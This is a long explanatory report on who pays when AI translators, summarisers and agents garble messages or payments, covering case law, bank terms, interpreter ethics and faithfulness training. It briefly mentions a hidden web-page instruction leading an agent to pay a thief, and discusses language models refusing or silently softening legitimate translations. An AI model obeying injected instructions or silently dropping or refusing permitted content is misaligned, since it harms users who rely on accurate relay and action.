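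National law can weaken such terms. English law generally requires a business that supplies a service to take reasonable care, and English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable exclusion in standard terms, even between two businesses. *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (Competition Policy International, 2026) reports a warning from the American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz that courts may look closely at a disclaimer by a company that in practice designed or controlled the agent. A furniture exporter that accepted a low cap on liability in return for a cheap tool may get less sympathy, since it could have hired a translator.

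For individuals, the cost of a claim may matter more than the law. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) reports on a symposium where bankers, technology companies and consumer advocates discussed AI agents that buy things. Participants doubted that many people would bring small claims against providers, because lawyers are expensive and most online services use arbitration clauses that prevent customers from suing as a group. The association represents American retail banks, which expect those customers to ask their bank for the money instead.

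### Why strangers can rarely claim lost money

The buyer would have to sue in negligence. If the provider had carelessly burned down the buyer's warehouse, the claim would be familiar. Financial loss is harder to contain, because a wrong price can affect the buyer, the shops it supplies and everyone who planned around their orders. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a New York court refused to let a lender that had relied on a careless audit sue the accountants for negligence. Judge Benjamin Cardozo warned against liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

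But Cardozo had allowed a very similar claim nine years earlier, in *Glanzer v. Shepard*. A seller of beans hired public weighers, who sent the buyer a certificate that overstated the weight by nearly 12,000 pounds. The buyer overpaid and recovered the difference from the weighers, although he had no contract with them. They knew who he was and that he would pay according to their figure.

The Leeds buyer's chances therefore depend on what the provider's system was doing. If the seller pasted its offer into a translation page, the provider did not know who would read the result or whether anyone would act on it. If a Dot translated the offer and emailed it to the buyer, OpenAI's system had the buyer's address and the price, which puts OpenAI in a position much closer to that of the weighers. The American courts that let recipients of telegrams sue were also dealing with a company that had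 the recipient's name and address. A modern court might still treat those decisions as a special rule for a public service.

English law reached a comparable position in *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1963). An advertising agency asked, through its own bank, about a client's finances. The client's bank gave a favourable reference, and the agency lost over £17,000 when the client failed. The House of Lords accepted that someone who takes responsibility for a statement can be liable for negligent misstatement to a stranger who reasonably relies on it. The agency's claim still failed because the bank had given the reference "without responsibility".

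A provider's warning that its AI makes mistakes could have the same effect on anyone who saw it. The Leeds buyer saw no warning, only an English email from a furniture company, but this also makes it hard to argue that the provider took responsibility for the price. German tort law is similarly cautious about pure financial loss, though German courts sometimes extend the protection of a contract to a third party. French law has no general bar on recovering such loss, so the buyer would mainly have to prove fault, loss and a causal link.

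Proving fault is also a serious obstacle. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. A Georgia court rejected Walters's defamation claim in 2025, partly because ChatGPT's warnings meant a reasonable reader would not have taken the text as fact, and partly because he had not shown that OpenAI was careless. Defamation has its own rules, but a trader would have the same difficulty proving carelessness. The telegraph judges in Illinois and Maine presumed carelessness from the error itself, but that presumption is harder to justify with a language model, since even careful developers can't eliminate errors.

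Competition Policy International reports that Frankfurt Kurnit expects that what counts as reasonable care now may look negligent once the industry settles on common precautions. If most AI translators compared the numbers in the two texts before showing the result, a provider that skipped this check would have trouble defending itself over a wrong price.

### Product liability and the new statutes

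Product liability would avoid the argument about fault, because a manufacturer has to pay for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, excluding property and data used only for professional purposes. According to its preamble, pure economic loss does not by itself create liability. Neither chair trader can use it, nor can a consumer whose agent agrees to a bad price. American product liability law generally excludes purely financial loss too.

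Suppose instead that the translator drops the word "not" from "Do not stand on the chair", and somebody who follows the English instructions breaks a wrist. The directive covers that kind of harm, though it would give no claim if the same error occurred in an email about prices. The provider would probably argue that the injury was caused by the false instruction, which is information, and that the preamble excludes information from the meaning of "product". The injured person would reply that the software itself was defective.

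The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped people bring negligence claims. Courts could have ordered providers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, and could sometimes have presumed that a provider's fault caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. Which losses were recoverable would still have depended on each country's law, so the buyer would have faced the same limits on recovering financial loss.

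California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, as Competition Policy International explains. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, or argue that someone else was at fault. Because the law covers users, a seller whose buyer sued it for damages could not defend itself by arguing that the AI translator acted autonomously. The law creates no new right to compensation, and a provider with a valid liability cap has little need for the defence it removes.

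### When a company's own chatbot gets it wrong

The best-known decision on AI errors is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada refused the refund and blamed the chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this defence "a remarkable submission" (quoted in PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026)).

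Rivers found negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88, plus interest and fees. The correct policy was elsewhere on the airline's website, but he saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. The case shows that a claimant can recover a small financial loss when they dealt directly with the company that made the statement and have access to a cheap tribunal.

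German courts have also refused to let companies disown automated statements. A few weeks after *Moffatt*, a court in Kiel held a business-information website liable after its software added to one company's profile a notice about another company's removal from the commercial register. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg ordered xAI to stop its chatbot, Grok, from repeating a false claim about how the campaign group Campact was funded. Both claimants sued to have a false statement taken down, not over a lost bargain.

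These cases help the chair traders only a little. Air Canada's chatbot spoke for the airline about its own fares, so the customer had one obvious defendant, the company that had chosen the chatbot. A translator, by contrast, passes on somebody else's offer. If a sales chatbot on the Lisbon seller's website had quoted €20, *Moffatt* would help the buyer claim against the seller, but not against the company that built the chatbot. Moffatt sued only the airline, so Rivers had no reason to consider what a software supplier might owe.

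The Kiel decision is a little closer, because the website was republishing official notices and its software garbled one, though the website published the result under its own name. An inbox summary that misstates a seller's offer looks more like the Kiel case than a translation does, since the email service writes the summary and presents it to its own user. But the service also sets the terms under which that user reads it, and Google already disclaims the suggestions its smart features make.

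### Banks make customers answer for their agents

Banks have used their own contracts to deal with the problem. By October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Citi were restricting AI agents' access to customers' accounts, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). Citi did not let outside agents log in or make payments. Bank of America said it would keep its restrictions while it developed ways to establish who is liable for a payment that an AI authorises.

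A ban does not stop customers from handing over their passwords, so the banks also changed their terms. In November, Citi told customers that they are responsible for what agents do on their behalf (PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026)). *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) reports that this applies even if someone hacks the agent, and that PNC and Citizens are among the banks taking the same position. Several of these banks are building their own AI assistants (Colliander's *Bankerna* (2026)).

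Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on 24 November. The bank told customers in a summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), that requests through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The clause itself is apparently firmer. Faisal (2026), in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, quotes it as treating such requests as authorised by the customer "without further verification", and estimates that the bank has roughly 70 million digital customers.

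The bank first took this approach with people. Under the May 2026 version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), customers were already responsible for everything their human delegates did, including transactions "you did not want or intend", unless the law prohibited it. A customer can sue a human delegate for the full amount, but the provider of an AI agent that pays the wrong person may have capped its liability at a few hundred dollars. The Wells Fargo agreement also gives the English text priority over versions in other languages, so a customer who reads it in Spanish bears the risk of translation errors.

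Under Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers* (2024), the login procedure exists to verify that the customer authorised a transfer and "is not intended to detect errors in the contents of my instruction". The customer owes the amount in the instruction even if it is wrong, so if an agent with the customer's password changes $4,150 to $4,510, the customer bears the extra $360. Once a domestic wire has gone out, Citi can get it back only if the receiving bank agrees. The customer has 30 minutes to cancel most personal transfers abroad, but that is little help to someone who set up an agent to avoid having to watch it.

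### What federal law may still protect

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, applied through Regulation E, limits what consumers owe for unauthorised transfers, and consumers can't sign those rights away in a contract with their bank. According to the Consumer Bankers Association's summary, consumers owe at most $50 if they report the problem within two days and at most $500 if they report it within 60, with no cap after that. The bank has to prove that a transfer was authorised. These rules don't cover business accounts, so they wouldn't help the chair traders.

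For consumers, the outcome depends mostly on what "unauthorised" means. The definition, which BankersOnline's *Part 1005* reproduces, covers a transfer made by someone other than the consumer, without actual authority, from which the consumer got no benefit. It excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the "access device" to, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, defines an access device as a card, code or other means of access to the account, which easily includes a password.

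Suppose a consumer gives a Dot the password to a bank account and tells it to pay a $415 bill, and it pays $451. If the law treats the Dot as a tool, the consumer made the payment. If the law treats OpenAI as the person who made it, the consumer had given OpenAI the password. Either way, the payment seems to fall outside the definition, so the consumer bears the extra $36 unless the payee refunds it. State of AI, an anonymous website, reports that no court or regulator has decided this yet.

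Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, argues that AI purchases could dramatically increase what banks owe under the 1978 act. The best support for this is that banks bear the burden of proof, and a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised (PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026)). But if the agent used the customer's own password, the bank may need to prove only that the customer handed it over. Lande's concern is more realistic for agents with their own credentials and spending limits, because a payment above the limit would be hard to call authorised.

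The banks' new terms look weakest in cases of hacking. According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, a consumer whom a fraudster tricks into sharing account details has not "furnished" an access device. A thief who steals the password from an agent's provider never got it from the consumer, so the statutory caps should apply regardless of Citi's agreement. The case is harder when hidden instructions on a web page lead the agent to pay a thief, because nobody deceived the consumer and the agent was using a password it was meant to have.

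Credit cards have a separate $50 limit, but it doesn't cover charges by someone with actual, implied or apparent authority to use the card. The Consumer Bankers Association considers it unclear, at best, how this applies to an agent that exceeds its instructions. Card networks voluntarily waive liability for unauthorised charges and let customers dispute purchases. These protections still may not help a customer whose agent orders 500 apples instead of five, one of the association's examples, because the shop delivered what was ordered.

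### Can a customer pay for more protection?

Western Union's clause for unrepeated messages was harsh, but customers could pay more for a service with a higher liability limit. OpenAI's 2024 terms for individuals included no such option.

| | Western Union, in Primrose's day | OpenAI's 2024 terms for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Basic limit | The price of the telegram | $100 or a year's payments, whichever was greater |
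| Who checked the message | The company, for an extra half-rate | The user |
| Higher limit for a checked message | Fifty times the fee | None |
| Insurance up to a chosen sum | 2% of the sum over long distances | None |

OpenAI's basic limit was more generous, since a regular subscriber could claim many times the price of one message. But a seller with €20,000 at stake couldn't buy more cover from OpenAI. Gray defended the telegraph clause on the ground that customers could pay for more protection, and that defence doesn't work for a provider that offers only one level of liability.

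The price of full cover helps explain why providers don't offer more. At one wrong price in 500 offers, full cover would be worth €2 per offer to the chair seller, the same as a perfect check. A seller that sends 100 offers a month would pay €200 a month, roughly ten times the price of a $20 subscription. The premium is 0.2% of the sum at risk, a tenth of the rate Western Union charged in Primrose's day. Many traders would pay that on a large order, but few would pay it on every email.

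Providers do accept some risks on their customers' behalf. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have promised to defend business customers against claims that AI output infringes copyright. A provider can study the risk of copyright claims across all its customers at once, whereas the cost of a wrong price depends on each customer's deal.

The broker Robinhood has limited the possible damage without accepting liability for it. Its customers' agents trade from a separate account with spending limits and an off switch, but the customer still takes "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent", under terms XOOMAR quotes from *American Banker*. According to State of AI, American Express has launched a scheme called Agent Purchase Protection, which may go further. A card company can build the cost of refunds into its fees, but a scheme for purchases would not help a seller whose agent agreed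 to too low a price.

Specialist insurers have begun to offer businesses cover for some of these losses. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, started selling cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London for AI tools that underperform. Its chief executive gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. Such cover suits a firm whose translator gets worse, but it may not help one whose translator has always garbled one price in 500, because that translator is performing as expected. Meanwhile, since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard wording to ordinary general liability policies that excludes harm from generative AI.

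Large banks and shopping sites may get better terms from providers than individual customers could, because agents need access to their systems. In March 2026 a federal court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from customers' Amazon accounts, even though the customers had given it permission. The case is now on appeal (Competition Policy International). A platform that can block agents could require providers to accept liability for their agents' errors as a condition of access. So far the banks have mostly used their power to protect themselves, though Bank of America is also working with providers so that customers can trace money an agent has moved.

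## What should a duty of faithful relay require, and who should pay for a breach?

AI providers' terms of service limit what customers can claim, but they don't define a correctly relayed message. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) reports that Anthropic's terms, for example, put the use of its services "solely at your own risk". A court would need a standard for what the translator should have done before it could make anyone pay for the Lisbon seller's lost €1,000 on the ground that the translator failed.

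Human interpreters already have a duty of faithful relay, which suggests one for AI systems. Faithful relay means passing on a message without material change, or telling the reader plainly about any change or omission.

### What interpreters promise

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Code of Ethics* requires federal court interpreters to work "without altering, omitting, or adding anything". They must also keep the speaker's level of language, so if a witness swears in Spanish, the interpreter must swear in English. They must correct any mistake of their own that they discover during the proceeding, and tell the court immediately if they doubt that they can do the job. Florida's state rule, *Florida Court Interpreter Rule 14.310*, also forbids summarising. Its committee note explains that the English record must reflect precisely what the person said, and that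 people who don't speak English should be on an equal footing with those who do.

Medical interpreters work under similar rules. *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005), from the National Council on Interpreting in Health Care, requires interpreters to repeat remarks even if they seem redundant, irrelevant or rude. They generally shouldn't replace a doctor's technical term with a simpler explanation, though they may ask the doctor to rephrase it. An interpreter who leaves out an important word corrects the mistake as soon as possible, and one who doesn't understand something tells everyone in the room.

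The duty to correct is worth copying for AI relays, because a provider may discover an error that neither trader can see. Suppose the translator's provider learns on Tuesday that Monday's version dropped conditions from Portuguese emails. If it tells the seller at once, the seller can write to the buyer before anyone books a lorry.

Some interpreters work less strictly. Conference interpreters often make "necessary adjustments to the speech", according to a glossary from U.S. Courts. Viezzi, who compared more than 20 codes and similar documents, calls the rules on accuracy "inherently fuzzy". The criticism is fair because languages don't match word for word, and two good interpreters will produce different sentences. But the fuzziness mostly concerns style and nuance, and changing €20 to €21 is clearly an error.

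### When a person has to check the machine

American health law already imposes a duty of this kind on hospitals and other health services that receive federal money. *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* (eCFR) requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the language is complex, technical or non-literal.

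The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces the rule. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' guidance letter, *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), allows for emergencies. An ambulance crew, for example, may use a translation program while somebody looks for an interpreter, but a qualified translator has to check the translation as soon as practicable. Where the rule doesn't require a review, patients should get a warning that the text may contain errors. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the regulation's provisions on gender identity. HHS confirmed in June 2026 that it would still enforce the protections against discrimination by national origin, which are the basis for the language rules.

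The rule places the duty on the hospital that uses the translation program, not on the company that made it. The hospital only has to follow a procedure, so it complies even if the human reviewer misses an error. The rule does not specify who compensates a patient harmed by that error.

Guidance for American state courts goes further. In *Machine Translation*, Spulak (2025) advises courts never to use machine translation for hearings, and to use it for documents only as a first draft for a professional translator. Spulak cites a 2021 study in which Taira and colleagues tested Google's translations of hospital discharge instructions and found that accuracy ranged from 94% in Spanish to 55% in Armenian. Even at 94% accuracy, a translated court notice might give the wrong hearing date, and a person who missed the hearing could lose the case or face arrest. Translation software has improved a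 great deal since then, but a person who can't read the original still can't tell whether the date is wrong.

### What each task allows

The duty has to depend on what the user asked the system to do, since a summary can't follow a ban on omissions.

| Task | What the relay may change | What it must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | The language | Every term, including numbers, conditions and degrees of certainty |
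| Paraphrase | Wording, order and, on request, tone | Every commitment, condition and refusal |
| Summary | The amount of detail | Conditions, deadlines and refusals, with a link to the original |

A translation of the chair offer has to include an equivalent of "subject to stock". A paraphrase could say "as long as we still have them", which makes the same reservation in friendlier words, but not "we have plenty in the warehouse". A good summary would be "1,000 chairs at €21, if in stock", which keeps the condition in three words.

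A good reason to define the duty by the type of term is that a program can recognise "subject to stock" as a condition without predicting how much losing those words will cost. That cost depends on the later market price of the chairs, so a provider could object to a duty that required its program to predict which terms will matter.

A long document such as a framework contract might contain 60 conditions, and repeating them all would defeat the purpose of a summary. The system can still relay the contract faithfully by stating that the seller's standard conditions apply and that the summary omits them, so the buyer knows there is more to read.

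A link to the original isn't enough. A buyer who sees "1,000 chairs at €21" has no reason to open the full email. The Canadian tribunal in the Air Canada case reasoned similarly when it refused to make customers check one part of the airline's website against another. The link is still useful to a buyer who wants to check the exact terms before spending money.

### False messages

Suppose the seller writes that the chairs are solid oak, but the seller's AI system has seen an email describing them as veneer. Deleting the claim would change the seller's message without permission, while passing it on would help mislead the buyer.

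The case for strict fidelity is that the seller is responsible for its own lies and the system may be wrong about what is a lie, since the email might concern a different model of chair. Traders also need to know that the words they receive are the other side's own, and they can't if a relay edits whatever it flags as false.

Medical interpreters have a strict duty to relay messages faithfully, with a narrow exception. NCIHC allows an interpreter to speak out to protect someone from serious harm, for instance when staff have overlooked a patient's life-threatening allergy. California's standards for healthcare interpreters, CHIA (2017), recognise a moral and sometimes legal obligation to tell medical staff about suicidal intent, child abuse or domestic violence.

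NCIHC is revising its standards, and the draft guidance in its *Supplements* puts milder steps before direct advocacy. For example, an interpreter who worries that a patient is taking two blood thinners asks the doctor whether that is safe and interprets the question for the patient. Direct advocacy is for cases where harm is imminent and nobody else is likely to prevent it.

An AI relay could use the same order, asking the seller about the oak before sending anything so that the seller can fix an honest mistake. Warning the buyer is a much bigger step, because it reveals the contents of a private email based on a program's guess. A misdescribed wood finish hardly justifies that, though a false claim that the chairs had passed a fire test would be a stronger case.

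### Abusive and ambiguous messages

The draft guidance for medical interpreters tells them not to leave out or distort words because they find them offensive, whereas many people would expect a well-behaved AI system to clean up insults. In one of the guidance's examples, an interpreter conveyed a surgeon's brusque tone and then asked the patient whether to raise it with the surgeon. The patient declined, explaining that they wanted a skilled surgeon and didn't mind poor social skills.

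Language models often refuse to translate unsafe content that Google's conventional translation service usually translates, according to *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025). *Translate, then Detect* (2025) found that a model tuned for translation refused less often than an ordinary Llama model in every language tested, so a general safety policy isn't the only option. Refusals can also block attempts to reduce harm. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026), which examined nine models, describes refusals to rewrite hate speech politely.

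Whether refusal is justified depends largely on who is asking. Someone who receives a threat in a language he can't read needs an accurate translation so that he can protect himself or go to the police. A sender who wants help making a threat more frightening has a much weaker claim, and the system can decline as long as it tells him it has declined.

Silent softening is worse than either. Suppose a supplier writes, "Pay by Friday or we cancel, you crooks", and the translator removes the hostile parts, including the threat to cancel. The supplier thinks it has given notice, but the customer doesn't know the contract is at risk. If the translator had openly refused, the supplier could at least have sent the message another way.

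Some languages force a translator to resolve an ambiguity in the original message. Turkish uses one pronoun for "he" and "she", and Spulak describes programs that choose by stereotype, making the doctor a man and the nurse a woman. A human interpreter would ask which was meant. An AI relay can also ask if the sender is available, or it can translate the likelier meaning and mention the other. It should mention the other meaning only when the ambiguity affects a commitment, such as a delivery date, because readers who see a warning on every sentence will soon ignore them all.

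### A relay that serves both sides

Court interpreters routinely work for people with opposing interests. The federal code requires them to be impartial and disclose conflicts of interest, and normally allows them to accept payment for court work only from the court. A translation service that two traders share could meet a similar standard by translating equally carefully in both directions, telling both traders that a machine is translating, and keeping what either tells it privately out of its messages to the other.

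An AI system that negotiated for both chair traders, rather than just relaying their messages, couldn't give either the loyalty that a human agent owes, because every euro it saved the buyer would come from the seller. A provider could instead run a separate agent for each trader and stop the agents from sharing information. A single agent that set the price for both would be closer to an arbitrator than a relay, and both traders should have to agree to that in advance.

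### Who chose the tool?

Under the choice-of-means rule from the Maine lath case, whoever chose the means of communication bears the loss from its errors. The rule fits some AI relays better than others.

| Situation | Result under the rule | How well it works |
|---|---|---|
| The sender used the tool | The sender bears the loss | Well, for offers |
| The receiver used the tool | The receiver bears the loss | Fairly well |
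| The platform inserted the tool unasked | None, because neither trader chose it | Badly |
| Each side used a tool | Each bears the loss from its own tool | Well only if they can trace the error |

The rule works best when the seller translates its own offer, because the seller can test the translator and check the English text for "€21", while the buyer may not know that a machine wrote it. The rule is harsher if the buyer insisted on a particular program, or if the sender never made an offer, like the Cleveland poultry dealer who seemed to have ordered turkeys.

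The buyer should probably bear the loss if its email program mistranslates a correct Portuguese offer, even though the seller chose to write in Portuguese to a firm in Leeds and must have expected somebody to translate the email. In that sense both of them chose the means of communication, but the buyer chose the program and knew it was reading a translation. The seller had no say in which program the buyer used and never saw the English text.

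The rule fails when a platform translates messages without asking the traders. Both traders chose the platform, but that choice means little if they didn't know it would rewrite their emails. The platform chose the translator and could have picked a better one, so the reasoning behind the rule suggests that the platform should bear the loss, even though it isn't a party to the sale.

*Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on AI agents that act on people's online accounts, proposes that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. An agent's provider would answer for actions outside the agent's authority and for missing logs, and account holders for knowingly overriding required warnings. By analogy, a trader who leaves translation on after seeing a clear notice and a button to turn it off has made a real choice. A trader who had no notice should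 be able to claim from the platform, but current law gives little support for this.

When each side uses its own tool, a rule that puts the loss on whoever chose the faulty tool can't be applied without a record of what passed between the tools. If the seller's English email included "subject to stock" and the buyer's inbox summary left it out, the buyer bears the loss. But if the seller's translator weakened the condition to "stock to be confirmed" and the summary dropped those words as a minor detail, both tools contributed to the loss, and the rule provides no way to divide it.

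### Who could have prevented the loss most cheaply?

Another approach is to put the loss on the cheapest avoider, the party who could have prevented it at the lowest cost. A one-in-500 risk of losing €1,000 is again an expected loss of €2 per message. If confirming the main terms takes 20 cents' worth of someone's time and catches every such error, it saves an average of €1.80 per message. It would break even if it caught only one error in ten. These figures are illustrative.

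The American judge Learned Hand turned this kind of comparison into a test for negligence. As *Operational Agency* (2026) explains, a person is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) times the size of the loss (L). Here B is €0.20, and P × L is 0.002 × €1,000, or €2. Skipping the confirmation is careless because B is only a tenth of P × L.

*Operational Agency* applies the formula to AI developers, for whom the burden might be the cost of content filters or human oversight. The formula is practical for garbled messages because a claimant only has to show that a cheap check would have caught the error, not explain why a language model wrote €20.

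The same arithmetic shows when each precaution makes sense. The costs below are assumptions, and each precaution is assumed to catch every error.

| Precaution | Cost per message | Worth taking if an error would cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's program compares the two texts | 1 cent | €5 |
| A trader confirms the main terms | 20 cents | €100 |
| A human translator reviews the text | €30 | €15,000 |

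The health rule looks sensible on these figures, because a mistake in a consent form can easily cause more than €15,000 of harm. But a chair seller who stands to lose €1,000 doesn't need a translator to review every offer.

The case for checking is weaker if the aim is to prevent waste, because the €1,000 the seller loses goes to the buyer. Wasted transport averages 30 cents per message, so a 20-cent confirmation is worthwhile only if it catches more than two-thirds of errors.

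The cheapest avoider also depends on the error. The seller can easily check a price, but neither trader is likely to notice a missing condition, because the seller can't read the translation and the buyer doesn't know the condition existed. The provider's system has both texts, so the provider is probably the cheapest avoider of that error.

### Strict liability

*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) briefly defines the common ways legal systems make a provider pay. Under strict liability, the claimant has to prove that the defendant's actions caused the harm, and how careful the defendant was doesn't matter. Comparative negligence assigns each side a percentage of the responsibility.

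Strict liability would spare the chair traders an argument about how a language model works. It would also give the provider a reason to reduce errors that no court would call careless. The obvious objection is that if the provider couldn't tell offers from birthday greetings, people sending greetings would help pay to insure furniture sellers. The provider could respond as the telegraph companies did, by setting a low limit on its liability for ordinary messages and selling a higher limit to customers who declare what is at stake.

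Users might also stop checking if somebody else always paid. A court could reduce the award when a user ignored a specific warning, such as a notice that the figures in the two texts differ. A general statement that AI makes mistakes shouldn't count, because it doesn't help the user work out which message to check.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) traces the debate between strict liability and negligence back to Roman times. In the mid-twentieth century, American courts adopted strict liability for defective products because injured people struggled to prove negligence. The rules for design defects and inadequate warnings have since moved back towards negligence, while liability for manufacturing defects has remained strict. The paper presents truly strict liability as a workable option for AI.

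A wrong price resembles a manufacturing defect because it departs from what the product normally does, but every copy of the program is the same, which suggests a design defect. Product liability law has also mostly refused to extend strict liability to purely financial loss.

### Negligence

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) questions whether negligence-style rules that depend on foreseeable harm suit AI agents, whose behaviour is highly unpredictable. This is less of a problem for a relay, because developers know that translators sometimes change numbers and drop conditions, even if they can't predict which offer will go wrong. The paper also suggests a higher standard for agents built for a particular field. A product sold for translating contracts should therefore check every condition, while a free general chatbot might be held to a lower standard.

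Evidence is a bigger problem, since the provider usually holds the records. *Acting with AI* (2026) prefers fault-based liability, but accepts that strict liability compensates victims better when evidence about the interaction is unavailable. It also argues that missing evidence isn't neutral if the developer or deployer controlled the logs. A court could go further and presume carelessness when a provider kept no usable record, much as the Illinois and Maine judges did when a telegraph company couldn't explain an error.

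Providers would reasonably object that keeping every message creates a privacy risk, but the traders could hold the records themselves. A provider that gave the traders both texts shouldn't face the presumption. With that adjustment, negligence looks like the better general rule for a tool that a trader chose, because the trader can compare products and decide how much checking to pay for. The case for strict liability is stronger against a platform that adds a translator without being asked, because its users never had that choice.

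### Sharing the loss

A court could also divide the loss. Suppose the Leeds buyer sues over its €150, and a jury puts 10% of the fault on the buyer, 30% on the seller and 60% on the provider. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the buyer can claim €45 from the seller and €90 from the provider. If the buyer can't collect from the provider, it gets only €45. Under joint and several liability, the buyer can collect the full €135 from either defendant, which then has to recover the other's share.

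Nguyen and colleagues suggest a narrow exception that would apply joint and several liability to people who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. It would protect victims when jurors shift blame from the AI to someone who can't pay. Participants in the experiment rarely moved a fault percentage across a legal threshold after learning what it would cost, which lessens the worry that jurors would adjust their findings to get around the rule.

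The exception is too broad for garbled messages because it covers users as well as companies. If the buyer had lost €15,000, a careless seller might have to pay €13,500 and then try to recover the provider's €9,000 share under terms that cap the seller's claim at a few hundred dollars. Limiting the exception to providers and platforms, the defendants most likely to be able to pay, would avoid this.

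The traders could instead split the loss equally. Each would then expect to lose €1 per message, still five times the cost of a confirmation. Both might confirm the same terms and waste 20 cents, or neither might confirm because each expects the other to. An equal split is crude, but it suits cases where the seller's translator and the buyer's summary each caused part of the loss and nobody can work out how much.

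## Can a model be trained to relay faithfully?

Developers can train a model to stick more closely to its source, which should prevent some losses. But the training relies on a program to recognise unfaithful text, and the model tends to keep making the errors that program misses.

### How ordinary training works against fidelity

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text. This makes it fluent, but the most likely word isn't always the one the sender used. Developers then train it on examples of particular tasks, and it can learn to copy their flaws. XSum, a widely used collection for summarisation, contains about 200,000 BBC news articles and treats the opening sentence of each as a summary of the rest. Journalists often put facts in that sentence that they don't repeat. For *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual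 Entailment Feedback* (2023), Roit, Ferret and colleagues had people compare 100 of these opening sentences with the articles. The raters judged the sentence fully supported in only 23.6% of their ratings. A model that imitated such examples perfectly would add unsupported details most of the time.

Next, people compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. They may well prefer the smoother or more confident version, especially if they don't check it against the source, but the evidence for this is less direct. Roit and colleagues looked at a model that Stiennon and colleagues had trained on people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. An automatic check for faithfulness passed 94.6% of its summaries, against 94.1% for a model trained only on examples. Training on preferences made the summaries about a third longer but hardly any more faithful.

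Developers usually train a second program, called a reward model, to predict what raters will like. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that reward models can score a plausible explanation above a faithful one because they are given only the text, not the computation behind it. The survey is about models explaining their own reasoning, but a rater who reads an English translation without the Portuguese original has much the same problem.

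Customers also like answers that read easily. In March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant in response to user feedback, partly to cut unnecessary caveats, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The update was also meant to improve accuracy, and a chatbot's own caveats are often worth cutting. But a model that has learned to drop "perhaps" from its own answers might also drop it from somebody else's message, though this is only a guess. It would fit Belem and colleagues' finding that most models raised the certainty of a text more often than they lowered it.

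Even rewarding correct answers can make a model's reasoning less faithful to its source. *GRACE* (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model (1.7 billion parameters) to answer questions about a given text and rewarded it only for its answers. The answers improved, but the score for how well the text supported its reasoning fell from 67.7 to 63.6. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) found that this kind of training made unsupported reasoning worse even when the final answer was right. A model that gets a price right by guessing what chairs usually cost will misreport an unusual offer.

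### Better examples

The simplest remedy is to filter the training examples. Developers collect pairs of original and rewritten texts, run an entailment check on each pair, discard those that fail and train the model on the rest. When Roit and colleagues did this with the BBC articles, the check rejected 40% of the examples. Human raters then found 31.3% of the model's summaries fully supported, compared with 27.3% for a model trained on all the examples. Each figure has a margin of error of about five points, so the difference could be due to chance.

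Preference training also shows the model what to avoid. The developer takes a faithful and an unfaithful version of the same source and adjusts the model to make the faithful one more likely relative to the other. For the Lisbon offer, the pair could be two English emails that are identical except that one has €21 and the other €20. Because the developer can create the unfaithful version by changing a single term, the training can concentrate on prices, negations and conditions.

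*Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) uses preference training to reduce translated material that has no basis in the source, but warns that the trained models may still produce some. An older method, CLIFF, also contrasted good summaries with deliberately spoiled ones, and Roit's raters found 28.3% of its summaries fully supported. This may be partly because its "good" summaries were the unreliable BBC sentences, and a model can learn little from contrasting two versions if neither is faithful.

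### Rewarding a faithfulness score

Roit and colleagues got much better results from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and a score tells it how well it did. Their method had four steps:

1. The model writes a summary of an article.
2. An entailment classifier estimates the probability, p, that the article supports the summary.
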